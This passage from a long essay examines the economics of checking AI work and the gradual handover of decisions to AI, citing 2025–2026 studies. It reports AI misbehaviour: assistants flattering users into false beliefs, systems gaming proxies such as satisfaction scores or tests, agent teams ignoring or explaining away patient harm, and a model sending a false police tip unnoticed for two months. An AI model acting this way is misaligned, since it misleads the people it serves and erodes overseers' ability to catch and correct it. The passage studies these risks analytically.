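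Liability works best when a victim can trace the loss to a firm that can pay. If a foundry contract turns out badly after ten years, the firm may have closed. Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks from very capable AI. They also say insurers can't set prices without standard incident reports and records of what the systems did. And nobody can sue over a country's lost ability to change course, so a firm that is fully liable for ordinary damage could still ignore that loss.

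### Where future checkers come from

The number of people who can check may also shrink. In the simpler version of the model, experience changes according to

$$\dot{S}_{nm} = T_m + T_{sim} - d\,S_{nm}$$

People spend a share $T_m$ of their time on work that machines could also learn to do, and a share $T_{sim}$ practising in simulations. Experience is lost at a rate $d$ as skills fade or people retire. If all three stay constant, experience settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/d$.

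Suppose buyers spend 40 per cent of their time on routine orders and 5 per cent practising, and their experience fades by 10 per cent a year, so that it settles at 4.5. The company then automates most orders, and routine work falls to 10 per cent of the buyers' time. After ten years, at the same pay, each check costs about 73 per cent more than before. Experience eventually falls to 1.5, and each check then costs three times as much as it did before automation. To prevent the decline, the company would have to raise practice from 5 to 35 per cent of working time.

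Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money now but loses the people who would have been its experts in fifteen years. Training is also a poor investment for any one firm, because rivals can hire the people it trains. The equation is probably too pessimistic, because it includes learning from doing and practising but none from checking. An apprentice who reviews AI orders beside a good buyer would surely learn something.

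Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, models the same mechanism with an explicit delay. If experts need $L$ years to develop, a fall in hiring doesn't affect their number for $L$ years, after which it declines towards a lower level. A country could therefore cut training for a decade without seeing a shortage of experts. By then, the correction delay would include the years needed to train new ones.

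Gan says that this prediction "remains untested". The evidence on the first step, fewer junior jobs, is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Gan tested entry-age employment and found no significant effect, but the test couldn't observe hiring, where other researchers had found the change. Gan also cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that AI's apparent effect on hiring shrinks sharply once they account for remote work. Separately, other researchers have begun to measure whether today's workers are already losing skills.

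The other loop involves existing experts. When a senior buyer corrects an AI system's order and explains why, the company records the correction and can use it to train the next version. In the model, these records grow by $\beta T_{nm}$, where $T_{nm}$ is the time experts spend steering and checking and $\beta$ is how much of their work the company captures. The records add to $K_{IP}$, which lowers the cost of automating the task. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse".

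All the buyers might be better off if none of them supplied this knowledge. But if one refuses, the company can pay another with similar knowledge, so each has a reason to take the money. The argument is weaker for an expert whose knowledge is rare, or whose skill lies in situations that keep changing. The same records can also help people check, since a library of past failures would let a less experienced buyer recognise a bad contract sooner. Catalini and colleagues want companies to collect records for this purpose. So the loop speeds up automation, but its effect on the gap depends on whether the cost of doing the work or the cost of checking it falls faster.

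### The Hollow Economy and the Augmented Economy

Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as something people have to maintain. They measure it by $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1. If human effort and the gap stay constant, and the gap is positive, it settles at

$$\tau^* = \frac{T_{nm}}{T_{nm} + \eta\,\Delta m}$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly AI systems drift from people's intentions when people can't check them. The amount of AI work that uses up resources without doing what anyone wanted is

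$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)\,L_a$$

$L_a$ is the total amount of AI work, and $s_v$ here is the verifiable share of that work. Suppose people at the pump company spend 20 per cent of their time on steering and checking, and $\eta$ is 1. With a gap of 20 per cent, alignment settles at one half. The company's AI does 70 tasks. Nobody checks 30 of these, and half of the unchecked tasks, 15, are waste. If the gap grew to 60 per cent and people made no extra effort, alignment would fall to one quarter.

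This waste looks like real output. An AI tutor might raise its satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers, or a program might pass every test yet contain a serious security flaw. In the Hollow Economy, such work expands until it takes resources away from consumption and useful investment. Official output may boom and people may be rich on paper while the infrastructure they rely on grows more fragile. Catalini and colleagues expect this to end more often in a sudden crisis, with many systems failing together, than in a slow decline.

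One of their examples is Zillow Offers, a house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued homes. It shows how unchecked errors can build up, but Zillow was spending its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop. The Hollow Economy requires losses that fall mainly on others or stay hidden for much longer.

The path to it requires misalignment, because $X_A$ is zero when $\tau$ is 1, even if nobody checks anything. It doesn't require AI systems to plot together or take over. Catalini and colleagues discuss experiments in which AI models deceived people, but the equations would work equally well with systems that openly pursue a bad proxy. Assuming misalignment goes further than Kulveit and his co-authors do, since they expect people to lose influence even if AI systems do what their operators want. The model also leaves out a problem with perfectly aligned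 systems that nobody could check. An economy of such systems would have no waste, yet people would be unable to notice when they wanted something different.

In the Augmented Economy, AI work grows only as fast as people can verify it. Companies would buy tools that condense what AI systems do into signals an expert can read quickly. Simulators would replace some of the lost apprenticeships, as they already train pilots for emergencies. Engineers would design AI systems to act cautiously when nobody can check them, which lowers $\eta$. Liability and compulsory insurance would raise the budget $B$. Governments would pay for shared records of failures, because a firm that discovers a new kind of error helps its rivals as well as itself.

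MIT Sloan reports that Catalini advises governments to change incentives more than to slow AI, because he doubts that limits on its use would survive competitive pressure. His own remedies face the same pressure. If a country imposes strict liability, its firms pay \$60 for work that foreign rivals do for \$25. Catalini and colleagues therefore propose that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the providers can prove they meet safety standards. This would protect firms' sales at home but not abroad.

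Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* describes the paper as an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations. The warning is stronger than the model supports. Catalini and colleagues take pay, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and only sketch the comparison between the two economies. The likelihood of the Hollow Economy depends on numbers, such as $\eta$, that nobody has measured.

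### Does checking have to stay expensive?

Gan gives a simple formula for the share of AI output that gets a check:

$$\phi = \min\left\{1,\; m + (1-m)\frac{V}{\kappa G}\right\}$$

$m$ is the share of checking that is mechanical, $V$ is the amount of human checking available, $\kappa$ is the amount of human checking each piece of work needs, and $G$ is the number of pieces. If a fifth of the checking is mechanical and people can cover half the rest, 60 per cent of the output gets checked. If output then doubles while the amount of human checking stays the same, the share that gets checked falls to 40 per cent.

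People can sometimes increase $V$ quickly. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, Gan found that papers had received about four reviews each since 2021, even as submissions grew. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them, so counting reviews may overstate the amount of checking.

Better-designed output can lower $\kappa$. *The Checking Problem* (2026) studied AI tools for regulated firms and found that people had to review everything a plain tool produced, because its output didn't show which parts they could skip. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share they had to review fell to 49 per cent, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. A version that also verified its own work reduced the share to 44 per cent, but it was the only one to break the limit. *Epistemic Infrastructures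 of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) adds that the work of setting out claims and evidence clearly is done once and saves time for every later checker.

AI can also do part of the search for errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides this search between two AI components. The first goes through a mathematical solution in large and small pieces and lists possible errors. The second decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Judging a listed error is easier than finding one because it concerns a single claim. Compared with taking a vote among repeated AI judgements, the method cut the number of wrong solutions that reached human experts by 46 per cent on average, or 57 per cent after extra training, while rejecting at most 5 per cent of correct ones. It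 also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed.

Experts still had a lot of checking to do. Suppose AI produces 1,000 solutions to research-level problems, of which 50 are correct. At the rates Nie and colleagues measured on their hardest test, voting would leave experts with about 610 wrong solutions to read, and the trained method about 360. The researchers deliberately used fairly weak models. Stronger ones might do better, but they would also produce solutions with subtler mistakes.

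These results are evidence that checking costs can fall, but the incentive problem remains. If the \$50 check becomes a \$25 check, checked work costs \$35, and a firm that bears \$15 of the loss still prefers to skip the check, for a total cost of \$25. However, the share of the loss it must bear before checking is worthwhile drops from 83 to 42 per cent. If the amount of AI work doubles every year, halving the cost of each check keeps the total checking bill steady for only one year.

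### Using AI to check AI

A firm that finds human checkers too expensive can have AI do all the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect this to appear to lower the cost of checking but make alignment worse, because a checker trained much like the worker may have the same blind spots. They represent this by multiplying $\eta$ by a number much greater than 1. This is an assumption, but other researchers have measured how much AI checkers' errors overlap.

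Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. If $n$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten openly available judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.4. However many judges of this kind a firm added, the formula would never give it the equivalent of two independent ones.

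Correlated judges can still be accurate. The majority vote of the three leading models was right 93 per cent of the time on one set of questions, but only 68 per cent on a set about safety. Adding weaker models to a larger group of leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence, but the mixed group was slightly less accurate on the first set than the three leading models alone. A firm therefore needs to know both how accurate and how independent its checkers are.

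Other studies have found the same overlap. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between two different kinds of AI judge. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a shared failure looks exactly like agreement to the person supervising the checkers.

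A different checker can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), AI reviewers searched 30 pieces of code and writing for 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7 per cent of the errors. When a leading model from another company did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7 per cent, but still missed more than two-fifths. Two reviews by the other company's model did about as well, so the improvement may come from that model's ability more than its independence. The experiment was small, and Song had incomplete records for some reviews.

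In the earlier example, suppose an AI check costs \$2 and prevents 70 per cent of the loss. The task then costs society \$30, half as much as with the human check, and the firm would buy the AI check even if it bore only a quarter of the loss. Now suppose that, because of shared blind spots, the AI check prevents only 10 per cent of the loss. The task then costs society \$66, compared with \$60 with the human check. A firm with full liability would still choose the AI check if it believed the 70 per cent figure. Liability gives a firm a reason to care about errors, but the firm also has to know how many its checker misses.

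The firm can find out by having people check a sample. A full human check on one task in twenty adds \$2.50 to the average cost of a task, which even a firm in a competitive market might afford. This would reveal ordinary errors fairly soon. Sampling works less well for rare disasters, which a sample may never include, and for decisions that take ten years to judge. It also requires experts who can recognise a mistake. Without them, the firm is like the people in Christiano's story, who could only ask one auditor about another.

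### Proofs that a machine can check

Some work, such as mathematical proof, can become very easy to check. If AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before it. The program applies fixed rules, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the proof, and nobody has to understand the proof to rely on it. In Gan's formula, $m$ is then 1, and every proof gets checked, however many there are. Catalini and colleagues also list mathematical proofs among the cases where AI is safe to use because the answer is easy to check.

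They don't regard such cases as exceptions to their theory, because they count any check that a machine can do as part of the work and reserve "verification" for whatever is left. Their claim that verification depends on people is therefore partly true by definition. The model doesn't predict how much will be left, which is the more useful question.

Some of the work left to people is deciding what to check. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that in AI-assisted work generally, people still have to specify what they want even when a machine can test every result perfectly, and that the effort this takes grows with the amount of new work.

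The pump company could have a program check every order, at almost no cost, to confirm that no more than a third of its motors come from any one flood plain. A competitor would gain little by skipping this check. But somebody at the company would first have to realise that floods were a danger.

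## 2025 and 2026: what has been measured of the handover so far

The economics of checking depends on several numbers that nobody has measured, but researchers have begun to measure other parts of the argument. If companies were handing over their decisions to AI systems, those systems would be able to finish longer pieces of work, and managers would let them act without approval. People would defer to machines more often and practise their own skills less, and mistakes would take longer to find. Most of these signs could also appear without any loss of control, because a company might use excellent software every day and still be able to do without it.

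### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely quoted measure of what AI systems can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that the model would complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

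METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and runs each model six times on every task. It then fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

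By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the existing tests. METR warned that its measurements were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so it built a longer and harder set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

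A company that wants to stop approving orders needs a system that succeeds far more than half the time. A hypothetical model with a 50 per cent horizon $h$ of 40 hours and a slope $\beta$ of 1 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 10-hour tasks, and 95 per cent of the time on tasks of about 2 hours 6 minutes. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, but not 99 per cent ones, because they would require many more tasks and very short ones.

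The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individuals differ, the horizons could be longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

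The choice of tasks matters more for a handover. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score most of them. The people METR timed for comparison had little background knowledge of the project, much like new employees. The pump company's purchasing manager, by contrast, knows which foundry delivers late in August and which supplier is about to retire. METR found that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

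Some of the new tasks require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't say how fast the gap is closing.

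This is roughly the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals that Christiano expected in 2019. His forecast also requires the gap to last while companies hand over their decisions, and it is unclear whether it will, given the progress on judgement tasks.

### Work that people already delegate

OpenAI publishes unusually detailed figures on its use of agents. It told Kahn (2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*) that agents now do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release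 a system.

OpenAI has automated a great many tasks while reserving for people the decisions it considers important. It is harder to tell from outside whether people really make those decisions. A manager who reads an agent's summary and agrees with its recommendation has made the decision in the formal sense, as the pump company's directors did.

The results of this delegation are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November the agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Checking training runs, one of the jobs they do best, is a form of supervision that people would otherwise use to keep track of what the machines are doing.

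The writer and investor Ramez Naam used these data and similar data from Google to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate AI. Faisal reports that Naam put the horizon on real work, at an 80 per cent success rate, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the estimates that follow from METR's chart as 33 and 41 times longer. OpenAI agreed that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Employees may give agents the jobs they find difficult and do the easy ones themselves, which weakens the comparison. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a long horizon as evidence that companies can leave a system alone for that long.

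*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) offers some of the best evidence on companies outside the AI industry. Armstrong and Shah led a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. MIT Sloan says the group interviewed executives who were introducing generative AI, managers who oversaw it and employees who used it between 2023 and 2025. In their executive summary, Armstrong and Shah mention interviews and workshops with more than 50 companies, so the group also drew on companies it did not study closely.

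According to EconoTimes' summary of the findings, *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), workers in these companies spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating a process by hand. The researchers found no consistent change in the skills the work required. The shift towards supervision resembles the middle of the pump company's story, when buyers stopped placing orders and started watching for exceptions. But a list of duties doesn't show whether a worker supervising a system examines each result carefully or approves it in a few seconds. The companies had also volunteered to discuss early experiments, mostly with systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

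German petrol stations are a clearer case of delegation because software there sets the prices customers actually pay. Nobody knows how common such arrangements are across the economy. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) looked for signs that economic activity is passing from people to AI agents and robots. They found figures for investment, robots, electricity use and the number of firms that have adopted AI, but no consistent global data on which tasks companies delegate, how complete their records are, or how often people overrule the system.

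Adoption figures are a poor measure of how much decision-making companies have handed to AI. If a survey asks companies whether they use AI, one that uses a chatbot to polish its emails and one that lets software choose its suppliers would both answer yes.

### Jobs and pay

A handover might also show up in the labour market. The share of US output that goes to workers fell to a record low in 2026, but most of the decline happened before today's AI systems existed. Brynjolfsson and co-authors found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but its timing raises a similar doubt about whether AI was the cause.

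*Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring conditions for these entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly half of the 16 per cent decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors thought companies could hardly have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs so quickly. They considered higher interest rates and cuts at large technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic more likely causes. Researchers at the Economic Innovation Group reached a similar conclusion.

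This explains the early part of the decline better than the later part. AI may have replaced it as a cause once the systems improved. The missing junior loop that Catalini and colleagues describe would operate the same way if companies stopped training beginners because of interest rates.

Employment is also an indirect measure of who makes decisions. The pump company's directors could lose control of its investments while all of them stayed on the board. A country with full employment might therefore be far into a handover, particularly if most of its people worked as supervisors.

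### When people leave their judgement to a chatbot

Human control also depends on people being able to form their own view of what is happening. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how conversations with an AI assistant might weaken this ability, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

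The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Because a conversation rarely reveals what somebody truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for each problem. They separately looked for signs that a problem had actually occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message.

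An AI model rated each conversation on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. For actions, a mild case might be a user who asks whether to send a message now. In a moderate case, the user regularly hands over some significant decisions, and in a severe case, many decisions in several areas of life. The researchers used a system that grouped and summarised conversations without showing them any user's words.

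| Type of distortion | A severe case | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

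These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The most common mechanism was flattery. Users described a suspicion, for example that relatives and colleagues were spying on them, and the assistant agreed emphatically. Some users then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In the cases involving actions, users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, and later said the words weren't really theirs.

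The risk was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8 per cent of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The study's definition of disempowerment leaves out much of what would matter in the economy, so the low rate for software is only limited reassurance. A programmer who accepts code without reading it isn't necessarily acting against her values. Sharma and colleagues also don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on what they value, so the pump company's buyers could forget how to judge a foundry and hardly appear in these figures.

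Sharma and colleagues say the rates of actual harm are probably a lower bound, because users seldom return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. But rating errors could make the figures too high. Although more than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human rating, moderate and severe are only one level apart. The 0.076 per cent corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If the AI wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 5,000 as severe, it would add about 300 false cases.

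The researchers also studied conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed, different people had begun leaving ratings, or users had begun trusting it with more personal matters.

Users gave these conversations more approval than average. A model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher. This is a small but real example of a proxy failing to track what it is meant to measure. A company can easily collect short-term approval and train its systems on it, but the user's interests over several years are much harder to measure. An assistant trained this way can disempower users without having a hidden goal, simply because they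 like to be told they are right.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how these conversations could affect the wider economy. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with people who use AI. If those people work faster but their work reflects their own values less, important work could drift away from what anyone wants. The study measured the conversations but didn't observe the users at work.

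### Finding fewer polyps after using AI

Medicine provides one of the few measurements of how experts perform alone after working with a machine's help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others.

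The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the centres introduced it with those from the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients.

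The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they didn't assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres were much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in all, and doctors with less time for each patient will probably find less, with or without AI.

When doctors did use AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Their skills may have declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, but it seems at least as likely that the patients or the working conditions were different.

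Three months is also a very short time for experts who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less attentively because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. The difference matters a great deal for a handover, because a doctor can recover her attention within days, while a hospital would need years to replace a lost skill. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to show which had happened.

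### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

As companies hand over more work, AI agents increasingly supervise other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents would act as safely as one agent using the same model. The study used five versions of Anthropic's Claude. The agents in each team shared a goal, and none was told to deceive or compete with the others.

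In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below \$1,000 per patient. Treatment cost \$4,000, discharge cost \$500, and a missed case was fatal. The test had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. If the program treats $n$ of them, the average cost is

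$$\frac{4000n + 500(100-n)}{100} = 500 + 35n$$

Catching 27 of the 28 cases would require treating at least 27 patients, at an average of \$1,445 each. The budget covered only 14 patients, so staying within it would mean missing at least half the cases. The agents had to choose between catching the cases and staying within the budget, and the researchers used a single agent's choice as their standard.

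Each team had one manager and eight programmers, and each programmer built one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the difference was about 35 points, and with two weaker models there was little difference.

The researchers then had another AI model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't see that it would send sick patients home. When an agent did notice, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in an emergency. Staying within an assigned task is usually sensible, and an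 agent that rewrote everyone else's work would also be dangerous.

The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each one caught than the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged over the models. It also shows how much of that gain disappeared when the researchers compared runs that had done equally well at testing the program, finding harm and trying to fix it.

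| Arrangement | Extra cases caught | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The specification apparently worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part. The gain from the group chat was small enough to be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system.

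In a second task, the agents recommended news articles and had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the team behaved on another job. The explanation was weaker in this task, since testing, finding and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. A third task, writing proposals for consulting clients, produced a clear gap mainly with the oldest model.

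These experiments show a loss of oversight among helpful agents, without any plot among them or competition between companies. Appointing an AI agent as safety lead was a fairly simple remedy, and it worked. It makes the team behave more like a single well-trained model, which is valuable, but the people who own the team know no more about it than before.

### Two months to report a false tip

Few public cases show how long people take to notice an AI system's mistake. One comes from Anthropic, which reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In July, a small Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

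The harm was limited because the recipient's ordinary precautions marked the tip as spam, while the company that ran the model did not know about it. Almost all of the delay in correcting the problem came before people noticed it. Once they had, they could still decide on a response and carry it out, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One incident can't show how long such delays usually last. Cases found quickly may never reach the news, and nobody can count those still undiscovered. But Anthropic specialises in studying its models' behaviour and had a strong reason to watch them. The pump company would probably have fewer people reading its purchasing system's records, and a poor choice of foundry doesn't prompt a complaint from the police.

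### Use, delegation and the way back

There is plenty of evidence that people use AI. About half of American workers reported using it in January 2026, according to the MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026). There is also evidence that people delegate particular activities to AI, such as setting petrol prices and running research experiments, and the MIT interviews suggest that workers are doing more supervision and less hands-on work. There is less evidence of delegation by governments. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches, but members who do this may still decide for themselves how to vote.

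None of these studies shows that a company or government has lost the ability to take back decisions it handed to machines. The colonoscopy results come closest, because they concern how well experts perform with the machine off, but the doctors were still at work and still found most of what they had found before. Anthropic's response in October suggests that the company still had this ability, since it cut off its models' internet access as soon as it wanted to.

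Kulveit and his co-authors want to track, among other things, AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions and its use in making policy and law, according to EconoTimes. On their own, these measurements would show how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could still take it back.

To measure reversibility, a company would have to try working without the automated system. The pump company could switch off its purchasing system for a week, without telling staff the date in advance, and record how many orders they placed, how many were sensible, and what the week cost. Repeating the test every year would show the directors whether returning to manual purchasing was getting harder, while they could still do something about it.

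## 2025 and 2026: would people notice and stop it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that most accounts of a gradual handover are unrealistic about how people would respond. In these accounts, few companies test whether they could manage without their AI systems, and people who see the danger fail to act on it together. He thinks writers on AI risk have made too little use of sociology and history, which show that people often resist what a new technology does to them.

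### Feedback in the other direction

Jedlička says that the many feedback loops in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* all make matters worse. In one loop, automated companies spend their growing profits on weakening the rules that limit automation. He finds no negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it.

The reaction starts with how people interpret what is happening to them. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička writes that what the public blames for a round of lay-offs matters more than whether AI caused it. A graduate who blames AI for the early fall in hiring of young Americans may join a campaign against it, even though higher interest rates may explain much of that fall.

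Beliefs have more effect once people organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in its industry. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects a countermovement among people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and thinks the conflict could turn violent.

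The outcome might also differ by country. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore considers several different outcomes more likely than a single, worldwide handover.

His "social singularity" is the point when people's expectations of powerful AI change institutions enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it arrives. A forecast that people will lose control could then help prevent the loss.

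Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may delay change for decades. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. None of his mechanisms requires deceptive AI or an AI takeover, though he doesn't rule out either. He makes a good case that the path would be rougher than the scenarios suggest, but people could fight over the handover for years and still lose control.

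### Why a reaction might fail

Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people would "not necessarily" notice the problem and work together to stop it, because the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.

A remedy in one area can also increase the risk in another. If a government restricts harmful AI-made entertainment and news, it gains more power over what its citizens see. If citizens get more direct power over the government instead, policy becomes more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions. Kulveit and his co-authors do consider the checks that institutions place on one another, so Jedlička goes too far when he says that the scenario contains only reinforcing feedback. They argue that these checks could fail, but they support this with examples, such as the tobacco industry's campaign, and don't measure whether the checks are stronger than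 the reinforcing feedback.

They also argue that those who resist lose ground. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, people may end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. This makes Jedlička's point about divergence a reason for concern, but only if keeping people in charge greatly reduces a country's growth.

The outcome also depends on how quickly objections lead to a law. Suppose companies have delegated 10 per cent of their important decisions, and the share grows by a quarter every year. After five years it is about 31 per cent, and people begin to object. If a law takes two more years, the share will be 48 per cent when it comes into force. If it takes four, the share will be 75 per cent. If going back becomes too expensive at 60 per cent, the first law works and the second is too late, even though people objected equally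 early and strongly in both cases.

### What people resisted in 2026

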